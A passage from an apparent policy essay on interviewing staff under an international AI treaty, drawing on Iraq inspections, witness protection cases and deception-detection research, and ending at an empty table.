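The IAEA was more willing than UNMOVIC to compromise on how interviews were held. On 25 January, according to an IAEA statement (2003), a team flew by helicopter to a site in the north for a private interview, with Iraqi monitoring officials on board. The interviewee refused to talk alone, so the team held the interview with one of the officials present. UNMOVIC tended to call interviews off when people would not accept its terms. UN News' *As Security Council hears update of Iraq arms probe* describes a case in which a senior scientist came alone but declined UNMOVIC's format, and the interview did not go ahead.

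The IAEA eventually interviewed 17 people, choosing both the people and the places. According to the IAEA's account, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, people at first refused to meet inspectors without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for a tape recording. In the end, two people spoke alone and untaped. The IAEA said most of the 17 interviews had significantly improved its understanding of Iraq's nuclear capabilities, so it must have learned something from the observed or taped ones too.

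This doesn't show that the IAEA's approach was better. The IAEA already understood much of Iraq's past nuclear programme, and Iraq gave it a list of 430 key technical staff with their current workplaces. But the list Iraq gave UNMOVIC in December left out people Iraq had named in an earlier declaration. UNMOVIC's inspectors also talked to staff during ordinary site visits, not only in formal interviews.

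Even so, an inspector who turns down an observed interview may miss facts that the witness would willingly have shared in front of an official. At the invented lab, an inspector could ask the manager, with the company's lawyer listening, how she normally approves training runs and what records this creates. He could then ask to see her alone about the forty runs. If she refused, he would still know which records to check.

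### Why people refused

Blix suggested to the Security Council on 27 January that people might be refusing private interviews because they wanted evidence that they had said nothing the authorities did not want them to say. A scientist who met foreign inspectors alone could not prove to the security services what she had left out. This explanation fits the IAEA's experience, since a tape would provide such evidence almost as well as an official in the room.

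The tapes would have been equally useful to a government that had told its scientists what to say, and there are signs that Baghdad was managing the process. A British assessment quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* said that Iraq's monitoring directorate had selected the first three people who agreed to be interviewed. By then, 22 biological scientists and missile experts had refused. It added that even if Baghdad allowed the interviews, all the scientists would worry about their answers reaching the authorities.

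It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone is staying silent out of fear or under orders, because a person who expects to be punished for talking doesn't need to be told not to. The seven acceptances in one week could mean that the government had issued new orders, or that people who had been willing all along now believed it was safe to talk.

Some refusals had nothing to do with minders or tape recorders. Jacques remembers an interview in the 1990s that his Iraqi counterparts were eager to arrange, but they kept apologising because the man did not want to meet the inspectors. When they finally met, he was furious and berated Jacques throughout. Jacques was convinced that the anger was genuine and that the man was not hiding anything. Blix thought pride also explained some of the Iraqi government's behaviour, and had told his staff that they were not there to humiliate anyone.

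Saddam Hussein also had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he had weapons. The organisations that had concealed his weapons also protected him, so inspectors who investigated the concealment were learning how his bodyguards worked. He had some grounds for suspicion. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, UNSCOM's dependence on staff and help from a few governments created a strong perception that it was under American influence. A scientist who spoke to inspectors alone might therefore look like a spy. A government could have a similar worry about interviews with an AI lab's security staff, who know how the lab protects its models from theft and perhaps which intelligence agencies use them.

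The Iraqi leadership may not have fully controlled the refusals. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders struggled to decide how much to reveal, because neither admissions nor denials seemed likely to get sanctions lifted, and that they had trouble getting subordinates to carry out their wishes. Braut-Hegghammer said in a later seminar based on Iraqi records that the regime had found it much harder to make its own people cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised at the time. After years in which concealment had been the policy, a cautious official might well have thought silence safer, whatever the latest instruction was.

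Instructions probably best explain when people accepted interviews, and fear explains why a tape mattered so much to those who had agreed to talk. But nobody has accounts from everyone who refused, so it is impossible to say how many were following instructions and how many were afraid.

### What a refusal is worth as evidence

Squassoni notes that before the war, some people saw Iraqi obstruction as a hint of hidden weapons and others saw it as proof. After the invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles, only scattered munitions left over from before 1991. In its review of the lessons from Iraq, UNMOVIC concluded that most of what Iraq had declared after 1995 seemed accurate.

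So the refusals of early 2003 show how often witnesses may refuse even when the main accusation against their government is false. By Bayes' rule, a refusal should change the odds that a stockpile exists as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of refusal if there is a stockpile ÷ chance of refusal if there is none)

None of the first 16 people UNMOVIC asked gave a private interview, although Iraq had no stockpile. If the chance of refusal without a stockpile is 100%, a refusal is no evidence of one. Over the whole period, 40 of the 54 requests, or 74%, did not lead to a private interview. Some of those people might have agreed if the war had not intervened, but if 74% is taken as the refusal rate without a stockpile, a refusal would be at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as likely with one. After a refusal, an inspector who had thought a stockpile as likely as not should have raised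 its probability from 50% to at most 57%.

Treating refusals as independent makes the mistake much worse. Sixteen refusals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.35, would give odds of about 120 to 1 in favour of a stockpile that did not exist. If one order from Baghdad, or one widely shared fear, explained all 16, they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

Iraqis who avoided inspectors did sometimes have something to hide. In 1991, biological weapons staff dumped chemically deactivated anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces, on land surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks. The Washington Times (2005) reports that Rihab Taha, who led the biological programme, and other officials denied for years that the missing anthrax had ever existed. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated after the invasion, they said they had mainly been afraid to tell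 the regime where they had dumped it. They admitted the dumping only in 2004, when the regime was gone. Their silence had done harm by then. Blix said anthrax was the one case where he came close to asserting that Iraq still had forbidden material, before he decided the evidence was not compelling.

Something similar could easily happen at the invented lab. Suppose the manager did read all forty proposals the afternoon before she approved them, but on her own laptop, which the company forbids. She has complied with the treaty but could lose her job for using the laptop. She might refuse to see the inspector, or lie to him, and leave him believing that nobody had reviewed the runs.

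Refusals would be more informative at labs where most people normally agree to talk. If one in ten employees at law-abiding labs refused, and half of those who knew of a violation did, a refusal would multiply the odds of a violation by five, raising an inspector's estimate from 50% to 83%. Those rates are invented, but inspectors could estimate the first by interviewing staff routinely when they suspect nothing. They should also record who was in the room and how they asked for the interview. A team that stops talking after two years of cooperation would then deserve attention, though the reason might be a new company lawyer.

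### Choosing the room and the observer

Moving interviews to a hotel did not help much in Baghdad, because an official could come along. Blix told the Security Council in March that it was difficult to rule out undue influence anywhere inside Iraq, and that interviewing people abroad might solve the problem. The IAEA settled the arrangements for interviews abroad before the inspections stopped, and UNMOVIC intended to request some, but none took place.

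Jacques never expected much from interviews outside Iraq. A witness would have to leave the whole family behind and would be no freer to speak than at home. Resolution 1441 allowed families to travel too, but few people could bring every relative who might suffer for what they said.

An American engineer would gain little from flying to Geneva to discuss a training run. A Chinese engineer might feel freer there, but she would have the same problem with relatives, and the ministry would infer from the trip that inspectors thought she knew something important. Interviews abroad should be available to people who ask for them. For everyone else, a plain office rented by the inspectorate near the lab would probably be better. It would have to be outside the company's buildings, where door badges and cameras record who enters each room, and inspectors should use it for routine interviews as well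 as sensitive ones.

The treaty could also give employees the witness that many Iraqis wanted, but one who doesn't report to the lab or the state. The independently paid lawyer proposed for American employees could be that witness. If the company later accused an engineer of giving away a training method, her lawyer could confirm that the subject never came up.

A state official is harder to keep out. If the government insists on sending one, inspectors should at least prevent the official from carrying information between witnesses. A minder who hears the first of the four engineers explain the approval script can tell the other three what to say before their interviews. Inspectors could question all four at the same time in separate rooms, with a different official in each, and keep the officials apart until the last interview ends.

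### Recording the interview

Some of UNMOVIC's audio tapes were impossible to understand, and some of its video was almost useless because nobody trained had operated the camera. Written notes were not a good substitute, because inspectors who compared theirs after an interview found that they had interpreted the same answers very differently. Interpreters added to the confusion, since an exact translation was not always possible. In an AI lab interview conducted in Chinese, a dispute about whether an engineer said that an agent "could start" or "did start" a run might depend on a single verb, so inspectors would want a clear recording in the original language.

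The inspectorate should keep the only copy of the recording, sealed. Giving it to the employee would be unsafe because her manager could ask her to play it. If the lab accused her of disclosing a secret, or she disputed the inspector's account, a neutral arbitrator could listen to the recording and rule only on that dispute.

This would give her roughly the proof that Blix thought the Iraqis wanted. It would work only if her employer accepted the arbitrator's word, which Iraq's security services presumably would not have done. Phones would also have to stay outside, since otherwise the lab could tell her to record the interview herself.

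### Delivering the invitation

When the Iraqi government told UNMOVIC that three people had changed their minds, UNMOVIC could not know whether the decision was their own. A lab's legal department could create the same doubt by telling inspectors that a manager would rather not be interviewed. Inspectors should hand her the invitation in person and hear her answer with no one else present.

That still requires her to make a visible choice. In Baghdad, others could see who had agreed to be interviewed alone, and the UN announced failed attempts to hold private interviews in its daily press statements. A treaty could avoid this by requiring everyone on the inspectors' list to attend a private meeting of fixed length, perhaps 45 minutes, while leaving each person free to say nothing. A manager could not tell an engineer who explained the whole approval script from one who stayed silent. The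 inspector would still know who had refused to answer, and could compare the number of refusals with those at other labs.

Nobody tried this in Iraq. One weakness is that the lab could ask the engineer what she had said as soon as she returned to her desk.

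## Keeping interviewees safe and employed

If an engineer at the invented lab explains the approval script in private, her employer and her government may want to punish her for it. Her employer can dismiss her, and her government can prosecute her. A hostile foreign government may also take an interest in her once it learns from an inspection what she knows. Protecting her from one can expose her to another. For example, if she moves abroad, her own police can't reach her, but she loses her job and the police may conclude that she was a spy.

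### Punishment by governments

In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at a secret institute in Moscow, wrote in *Moscow News* that Russia had developed a new kind of nerve agent while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The security service arrested him the next month, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but still put him on trial behind closed doors a year later. Scientists and governments abroad protested, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994. His case shows that a government can sign a treaty and keep prosecuting someone who revealed what the treaty was meant to stop, although Mirzayanov had gone to the press and there were no inspectors yet.

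Iraqi scientists had several groups to fear after the 2003 invasion. Amir al-Saadi, who had dealt with UNMOVIC for the Iraqi government, surrendered to American forces that April and insisted that Iraq had no forbidden weapons. He was right, but the Americans held him until 2005. David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, said in October 2003 that a gunman had killed one scientist within hours of a meeting with Kay's team, and that another scientist had survived being shot six times. Nobody established publicly who was responsible.

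Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, buried parts and drawings in his garden after the 1991 war and offered them to the Americans in 2003. American soldiers arrested him anyway, apparently unaware that he was dealing with other American officials, but the United States later took him and his family in. He had something valuable to trade, which most interviewees would not. His arrest suggests that every agency that might break a promise of safety needs to be told about it.

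### When a foreign government knows the name

On 11 January 2012, a man on a motorbike killed Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, a 32-year-old Iranian nuclear scientist, by attaching a magnetic bomb to his car. The Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* describes this as the fifth such attack in two years. Iran's deputy UN ambassador said that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors and that UN agencies might have leaked information about him. According to RFE/RL, the deputy ambassador suspected that the killers had used both the Security Council's sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists. The IAEA replied that it had not released Ahmadi-Roshan's name and said, "We do not know him."

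Iran had already made a similar charge in November 2011. Its envoy said in a letter, quoted by Good Morning America, that the IAEA had made scientists targets by releasing their names. He also reserved the right to seek damages, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The IAEA report that prompted the letter named one scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Attackers killed him near Tehran in November 2020, in an operation widely attributed to Israel. Iran had refused the IAEA's requests to interview him, but this did not protect him.

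No public evidence proves that the IAEA leaked a name from an interview. Ahmadi-Roshan was not on the sanctions list, but Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani was, and he survived a car bomb in November 2010 before Israel killed him in June 2025. Intelligence services have many ways to find scientists, so an attack on someone who had met inspectors proves little by itself. But the IAEA can't easily prove its innocence either, because even if it shows that it never published a name, it can't show that no employee ever passed one on.

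Iran's suspicion of the IAEA has lasted. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) describes a dispute over a document about Iran's nuclear plans that had reached the Associated Press. The IAEA denied leaking it. In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

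The killings of June 2025 were much larger in scale. Israel's military said it had killed nine leading nuclear scientists on the first day of its strikes (Michigan Public's *Israel says it killed 9 Iranian nuclear scientists* (2025)). Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025) gives a higher count from later that month. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* puts the total at almost 20 and adds that the attacks killed many family members. An Israeli diplomat said the scientists "basically had everything in their mind", in an Associated Press story carried by Risingbd.

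Some people think of leading AI researchers the same way. No state is confirmed to have killed one over their work, though Iran's state television blamed Israel for the death of the Iranian AI researcher Ali Ehsanian in Nice. The circumstances of the death were not public when Ben Ari (2026) reported the accusation in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*.

Engineers in California or Shanghai are probably in little danger in peacetime. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow military action against AI hardware as a last resort, and a government frightened enough to bomb a data centre might also target the people who could rebuild it. With the inspectorate's list of a few hundred critical researchers, it would know whom to look for. The safest list is therefore short, with job titles and staff numbers but no home addresses or details of relatives.

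### Jobs, shares and visas

For most AI staff, the most likely harm is to their careers. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the clause within days, released most former staff from it and said it would not take back anyone's earned shares. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them.

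Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has barred developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It covers only staff whose work involves assessing or handling critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law does not mention international inspectors. An infrastructure engineer who answers an inspector's routine question about the approval script would probably not be protected.

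OpenAI's promise about earned shares also wouldn't protect the shares she hasn't earned yet. Suppose the invented lab grants her shares worth $4 million, and a quarter of them become hers each year. If it dismisses her after the first year, she loses $3 million, even though the lab takes back nothing she owns. It can do the same to her manager, who might be a better witness and have more to lose.

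A foreign engineer may also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. She already knows this, so the lab doesn't have to threaten her. Few companies do frontier research, so a private conversation between two research directors could also keep her out of the field without leaving any record.

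*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it studied suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation had discouraged more than 40%. These were well-known cases in which someone had made an accusation, so the retaliation rate should be much lower for people answering routine questions. It could be nearly as high for the few whose answers expose a violation.

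### Hiding who said what

The OPCW, which began investigating chemical attacks in Syria in 2014, had to protect its witnesses. Its reports refer to them by number instead of name. Its investigators also met many of them outside Syria, and the report on the 2018 attack in Douma calls one such place only "Country X". Witnesses who stayed in Syria had less protection. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, doctors from Douma told the news agency AFP that security officials had pressed them to give the investigators false accounts.

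Anonymity also made testimony harder to defend. Russia, Syria's ally, dismissed much of the testimony from abroad on the grounds that groups close to the opposition had helped find the witnesses. Investigators could not respond by identifying the witnesses.

Replacing names with numbers would protect people less well at an AI lab. If a report says that Interviewee 17 described a script that approves training runs, the lab can narrow the search to the few people who know about the script. If there are records, the inspectors could leave the interview out of the report, use what she said to decide which records to request, and cite only the records. But requesting exactly the right file the morning after her interview would identify her almost as clearly as quoting her. If the violation is not urgent, they could wait a few weeks and request twenty files when they need one.

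The inspectorate would also have to prevent governments from getting the key that matches numbers to names. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. Governments would presumably try at least as hard to break into the network of an inspectorate that held the secrets of leading AI labs.

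Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government may be able to identify interviewees without hacking. Article X requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary, but a later paragraph of the article requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer tells inspectors about a secret project, the later paragraph seems to entitle Beijing to her statement. An interview clause would need to explicitly exempt names and other identifying details from this sharing.

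### Pay guarantees and follow-up checks

A fund could pay the salary of anyone who loses a job after an interview. Two years' salary at $400,000 a year would give the engineer with the lost shares $800,000, but it would not replace the $3 million. A better guarantee would let her shares keep vesting for two years after the interview, even if the lab dismissed her, unless the lab could convince an independent arbitrator that it had an unrelated reason. The lab would bear the cost, so it would have less to gain from dismissing her.

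A weak performer who expected to lose his job might then hope for an interview, which is another reason for inspectors to choose whom they see. The lab could also leave an interviewee's pay unchanged but move her to a project nobody cares about, and it would be hard for any fund to decide how much compensation she is owed for that.

For a foreign employee, the more useful guarantee would be permission to stay and look for work for a year or two. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* points to S visas, which the United States gives to some foreigners who help with criminal or terrorism cases. At most 250 a year can go to informants themselves, and someone who only answered an inspector's questions would not normally qualify. Congress would have to create a new category or widen this one.

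Inspectors could find some retaliation by checking on people afterwards, perhaps after three months, one year and two years. They should contact everyone they interviewed, so that a call does not mark out the person who said something important. They could also compare the interviewees' departure rate with the lab's usual rate. Suppose 10% of staff normally leave each year and inspectors interviewed 100 people. About ten of them would be expected to leave within a year. The chance of 20 or more leaving by luck is roughly one in 500, assuming departures are independent.

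Comparing departure rates among interviewees and other staff would show whether a lab was punishing interviewees in general. It would not show whether the lab had forced out one engineer, because eleven departures instead of ten would look normal. The comparison also works only if inspectors chose interviewees more or less at random. If they mostly interviewed a troubled team, more interviewees might have left anyway. To judge an individual case, inspectors would need the engineer's account, her performance reviews from before the interview and her manager's explanation.

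### Treating retaliation as a breach

Scher and colleagues go furthest in making protection a treaty duty. Their Article X forbids dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, prosecution and other reprisals against whistleblowers, their families and close associates. It also cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent a protected report. Mistreating a whistleblower or leaking a protected identity would violate the treaty, and the Executive Council could respond by adding monitoring, confiscating AI hardware or calling for sanctions.

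These protections are for people who provide credible information about a violation or another serious danger. An engineer who honestly tells an inspector that she knows of no violation does not clearly qualify, and neither does one whose suspicion turns out to be mistaken. A lab could therefore easily find out who said something damaging, since that person would be the one claiming protection. A better rule would protect everyone from the moment they are invited to an interview, whatever they say and even if they refuse to answer.

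Enforcement is harder because the United States and China would both sit on the Executive Council, so one of them could be judging its own conduct. The threatened penalty is also too severe for most cases, since no government is likely to demand another country's chips over one engineer's missed promotion. A milder rule would probably protect interviewees better. A lab that dismissed an interviewee within two years of the interview would have to justify the decision to the arbitrator. If it failed, it would have to compensate her and accept more frequent inspections. Negotiators could reserve the charge of a treaty violation for arrests, travel bans, threats to relatives and other acts by the state itself.

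Even then, the protection comes after the harm. Prosecutors dropped the case against Mirzayanov only after he had spent about a year and a half defending himself.

### Relocation and the charge of spying

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety, and granting asylum to whistleblowers. Scher would extend asylum to whistleblowers' families. The draft treaty adds travel documents and help with safe transit. It cites two American laws as precedents. One from 1949 let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and one from 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

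A government could reasonably object that these are ways of recruiting spies or taking its best scientists, and both the first precedent and current American policy towards Iran support that objection. Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington offered up to $20 million "and possible relocation" for information about Iran's nuclear programme, including its scientists. The State Department justified this partly by saying that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuges. Iran's description of the offer is the title of Press TV's *‘Recruiting accomplices for crime’* (2026). If inspectors offered an Iranian scientist a new home abroad, the scientist would struggle to convince the security services that the offer was separate from the American one.

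Relocating interviewees also creates a commercial problem in AI. A Chinese researcher who moved to California for her safety could be working for an American lab within months, and that lab would gain a rival's methods. Beijing could reasonably suspect that this was the purpose of relocating her.

The objection applies strongly to large rewards and to any offer an inspector makes during an interview, but much less to a scheme that helps people only after they have been threatened. An office separate from the inspectors could run the scheme, under terms that every employee had read when the treaty took effect. It would move people to a third country that has no leading AI lab, replace their previous income and pay nothing extra for information. They would agree not to work for a competitor for perhaps two years. The office would not be allowed to require them to speak to an intelligence agency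 in return for help, though it couldn't stop an agency from approaching them later.

These limits would make the scheme less attractive to the people who need it. Waiting for a credible threat is also risky, because the first sign of one may be an arrest. A state can also refuse to let a researcher leave. *IRAQI SCIENTISTS STAYING PUT*, a short item on Military.com, reports that before the Iraq war the Iraqi government effectively ruled out sending its scientists abroad for interviews.

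Finding interviewees work at home would cause less offence than helping them emigrate, if they risk losing their jobs but not their freedom. In 1994 the United States, Russia and other governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Scher and colleagues cite it as a way to keep AI researchers employed once a treaty has banned their old work. A similar centre could hire interviewees whom labs had quietly shut out.

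If a researcher's own government decided to punish her and would not let her leave the country, the inspectorate could not protect her. Its inspectors should tell her this before they ask their first question.

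## Choosing interviewees, asking questions and spotting coached answers

Most research on interviewing comes from police questioning of suspects. Inspectors at the invented lab have an advantage over the police because they can compare most answers with detailed computer records. But the lab or the government may have had months to prepare the interviewees.

### Checking the staff list

The declaration names the lab's 500 researchers. Before choosing interviewees, inspectors should compare it with records the lab keeps for other reasons, such as the payroll, door-badge logs, accounts on the software that schedules training runs, and the names attached to code changes. Someone who submits training runs but isn't on the payroll may be a contractor or on loan from a ministry. An employee who hasn't used a badge for three months may be on parental leave or working in a building the lab hasn't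 declared.

The lab controls all these lists, so inspectors also need names from other sources. Suppose they collect 60 from research papers, conference programmes and professional profiles. If the lab had left 5% of such people off its list, the chance of finding all 60 on it would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%. A complete match would therefore be fairly good evidence that few such people are missing. It would not show whether the lab had left off researchers with no public profile, who are the people a government would choose for a secret project.

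To guard against impostors, inspectors should collect interviewees from their desks instead of waiting for the lab to send them. They can check each interviewee's face against the badge photograph, then ask her to log in and explain what her last few code changes were for. An inspector who has worked at a frontier lab could probably tell within ten minutes whether she does the job. Such inspectors are scarce, and the lab may suspect them of working for a rival. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers, which might ease the suspicion but would leave even fewer candidates.

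### Drawing names and keeping people apart

With 20 interviews available, inspectors might draw eight people at random from the whole list and twelve from the 40-person team that maintains the scheduling software. If the five people who know about the approval script are all on that team, the chance of reaching at least one of them is about 85%, compared with 98% if all 20 interviewees came from the team. But the random interviews give some protection against having picked the wrong team, and they show how ordinary employees answer the same questions. The lab will notice that twelve people came from one team, so inspectors should concentrate on a different team at each routine visit to keep their choice from always signaling suspicion.

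Inspectors should announce the names on the morning of the interviews. Five teams can hold 20 one-hour interviews in four rounds. The first round should include the people most likely to coordinate their answers, here the manager and the engineers who last edited the scheduling software. The others can wait in a room with someone from the inspectorate, with their phones in a locker. Half a day without a phone will annoy people, and inspectors should let anyone who asks to leave do so. Inspectors can't stop colleagues from comparing notes that evening, so a second day of interviews is less useful than the first.

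### Why demeanour is a poor guide

If a manager hesitates and looks away, an inspector may wrongly conclude that she is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

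Suppose two of the 20 people interviewed lie, and an inspector judges both liars and honest people with 54% accuracy. On average, she will suspect 2 × 0.54 ≈ 1.1 of the liars and 18 × 0.46 ≈ 8.3 of the honest employees. Only about one of her nine or so suspects is lying, which is hardly better than picking nine people at random. With Bond and DePaulo's separate rates for lies and truths, she would suspect eight people, including about one liar.

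If she believed everyone, she would be right about 18 of the 20. Experiments tend to obscure this because they usually contain equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effects of this convention.

People look for the wrong signs of lying, and few reliable ones exist. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence. An inspector could therefore misjudge an honest engineer who is nervous or answering in her second language. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) write in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* that nearly three-quarters of 158 possible cues have no relation to lying. In their own experiment, people who knew more about which verbal cues are valid were slightly better at recognising true statements, but no better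 at recognising lies.

A polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses, would not solve the problem. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council concluded that polygraphs can detect lies about a specific incident at well above chance, though well below perfection, and thought they would do worse at screening employees in general. In its example, an agency with ten spies among 10,000 employees uses a test more accurate than the research justifies. If the agency sets the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail, so it has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. Setting the test to fail fewer loyal employees reduces the total to 41, but then eight of the ten spies pass.

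Honest people who know they are under suspicion may react to a polygraph test as liars do. Liars may also learn to control their reactions, and a government hiding a project would have the time and motive to teach them. The Council thought polygraph screening might still deter people or prompt admissions, because people believe it works. At an AI lab, that benefit would have to outweigh the harm to honest employees who failed the test.

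### Account first, evidence last

The better-supported methods focus on what people say and whether it agrees with something the interviewer can check. The interviewer starts with an open request, such as asking the manager to describe all of last Tuesday, and doesn't interrupt the answer. An honest manager may explain the odd approvals before anyone accuses her, while a dishonest one has to decide what to leave out before she knows what the inspector has seen.

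An open account is seldom enough. *The Segmented Interview* reports that interview researchers have generally learned more by adding techniques such as asking the person to make a sketch, put events on a timeline or cover one topic at a time. The inspector then asks specific questions and shows her evidence last.

Asking questions before revealing evidence is central to a method called strategic use of evidence. If the inspector begins by showing the manager the log of forty approvals at two in the morning, a dishonest manager can invent a story that fits it. If the inspector first asks how the manager spent the evening, when she last approved a group of runs and who else can use her account, a story that leaves out the approvals will conflict with the log. An honest manager who approved the runs from home will probably say so. The questions narrow as the interview goes on, so that the inspector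 has covered the innocent explanations before revealing any evidence.

Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025) review the evidence for this method in *Scientific Interrogation*. In a Swedish experiment (Hartwig and colleagues, 2006), 82 police trainees each questioned a mock suspect who was either lying or telling the truth. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. When Luke and colleagues tested it in 2016 on American interviewers, many of them experienced professionals, the figures were 65% and 43%. Hartwig and Granhag, who helped develop the method, also co-wrote the review, so their enthusiasm needs some discounting.

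*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it early. It also found signs that small studies may have exaggerated the effect. In one test, five police officers questioned 150 mock suspects. They recognised 67% of liars and 74% of truth tellers when they revealed the evidence gradually, but only 54% and 42% when they saved it all for the end. Inspectors would probably do best to reveal evidence late, but in several steps.

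The method depends on the witness not knowing what evidence the interviewer has. This is a serious weakness at an AI lab, because the lab handed over the log and can tell its staff what is in it. Evidence the lab hasn't seen, such as the inspectors' own electricity measurements, would work better. Something a colleague said in an earlier interview would also work, but using it might reveal who said it. Inspectors should never pretend to have evidence they don't have. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, such bluffing can make false confessions more likely.

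### Unexpected questions and details to check

When several people may have agreed on a story, inspectors can ask each of them separately about something they are unlikely to have rehearsed. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009) tested this on pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, some of whom were lying. The liars' answers matched about as well as those of honest pairs on questions that liars would expect. But they matched less well when the interviewer asked where things were in the room or in what order events happened, or asked for a drawing of the restaurant. From these answers, the researchers could classify up to 80% of people correctly, and the drawings were especially useful.

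The method seems less useful with one person than with a group. In two later experiments, 169 people answered questions about their intentions, and unexpected questions separated liars from truth tellers no better than expected ones. Parkhouse and Ormerod's *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* also leaves open whether differences in the answers help interviewers make better judgements. At the invented lab, inspectors would put the drawings side by side after the first round.

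Truth tellers also tend to give more details that can be checked, such as the name of a person they spoke to or a document they opened. Two meta-analyses, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* and *The verifiability approach* (2021), found differences of 0.49 and 0.42 standard deviations respectively. The first found a smaller effect when people had an incentive to appear credible, as they certainly would in an inspection. With a difference of 0.49, someone who only counted checkable details would classify about 60% of people correctly, according to Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*.

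Inspectors can do much better than count details, because they can check them against the lab's records and with colleagues.

### From the laboratory to the lab

The table applies the accuracy figures to 20 hypothetical interviews in which two people lie, assuming each method is equally accurate for liars and truth tellers.

| Method | Accuracy | People suspected | Of whom lying |
|---|---|---|---|
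| Unaided judgement | 54% | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Strategic use of evidence, American interviewers | 65% | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Automated analysis of what people said | 74% | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Strategic use of evidence, Swedish trainees | 85% | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Even in the last row, most of the people under suspicion are honest. An interviewer's impression that someone is lying can therefore justify looking at more records, but it can't support a finding that the lab broke the treaty.

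The third row comes from Loconte and colleagues, who reviewed 25 years of research on detecting lies by computer and pooled the results of 3,653 models. The average accuracy was 74.4%, close to the 70% or so that trained people achieve when scoring statements by hand. Large language models had not raised the average. The estimate was only 62% for data from in-person experiments, which most resemble an interview, with a confidence interval from 45% to 76%.

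The research has weaknesses that would matter in an inspection. Only about one report in eight used data in which the researchers could fully verify who was lying. Nearly two-thirds studied complete fabrications, although real liars more often put a false detail into a mostly true account. An engineer at the invented lab could describe her week truthfully, with plenty of checkable details, and lie only about whether a person reads the proposals. Methods that judge the account as a whole would probably miss the lie.

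Participants in experiments also usually have little to lose and little time to prepare. The invented lab's engineers might stand to lose their jobs, their shares and possibly their freedom, and they might have a lawyer and several weeks' notice of the inspection. Nobody has tested any of these methods on AI researchers in a treaty inspection, so the percentages are best read as a rough ranking of the methods.

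### Signs of coaching

A coached answer is one that people have prepared or agreed in advance to fit an official account. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* that liars often prepare a story and stick to it, so contradictions between interviews don't normally expose them. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which covers 52 studies, found strong evidence that liars are about as consistent between statements as truth tellers. Contradictions within a single statement were slightly more common among liars, but the effect was small and fragile. An engineer may therefore be lying even if her story stays the same, and if she corrects herself, it may be because she has remembered something.

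Inspectors can still notice signs that a group has prepared together. Each has an innocent explanation they should test.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
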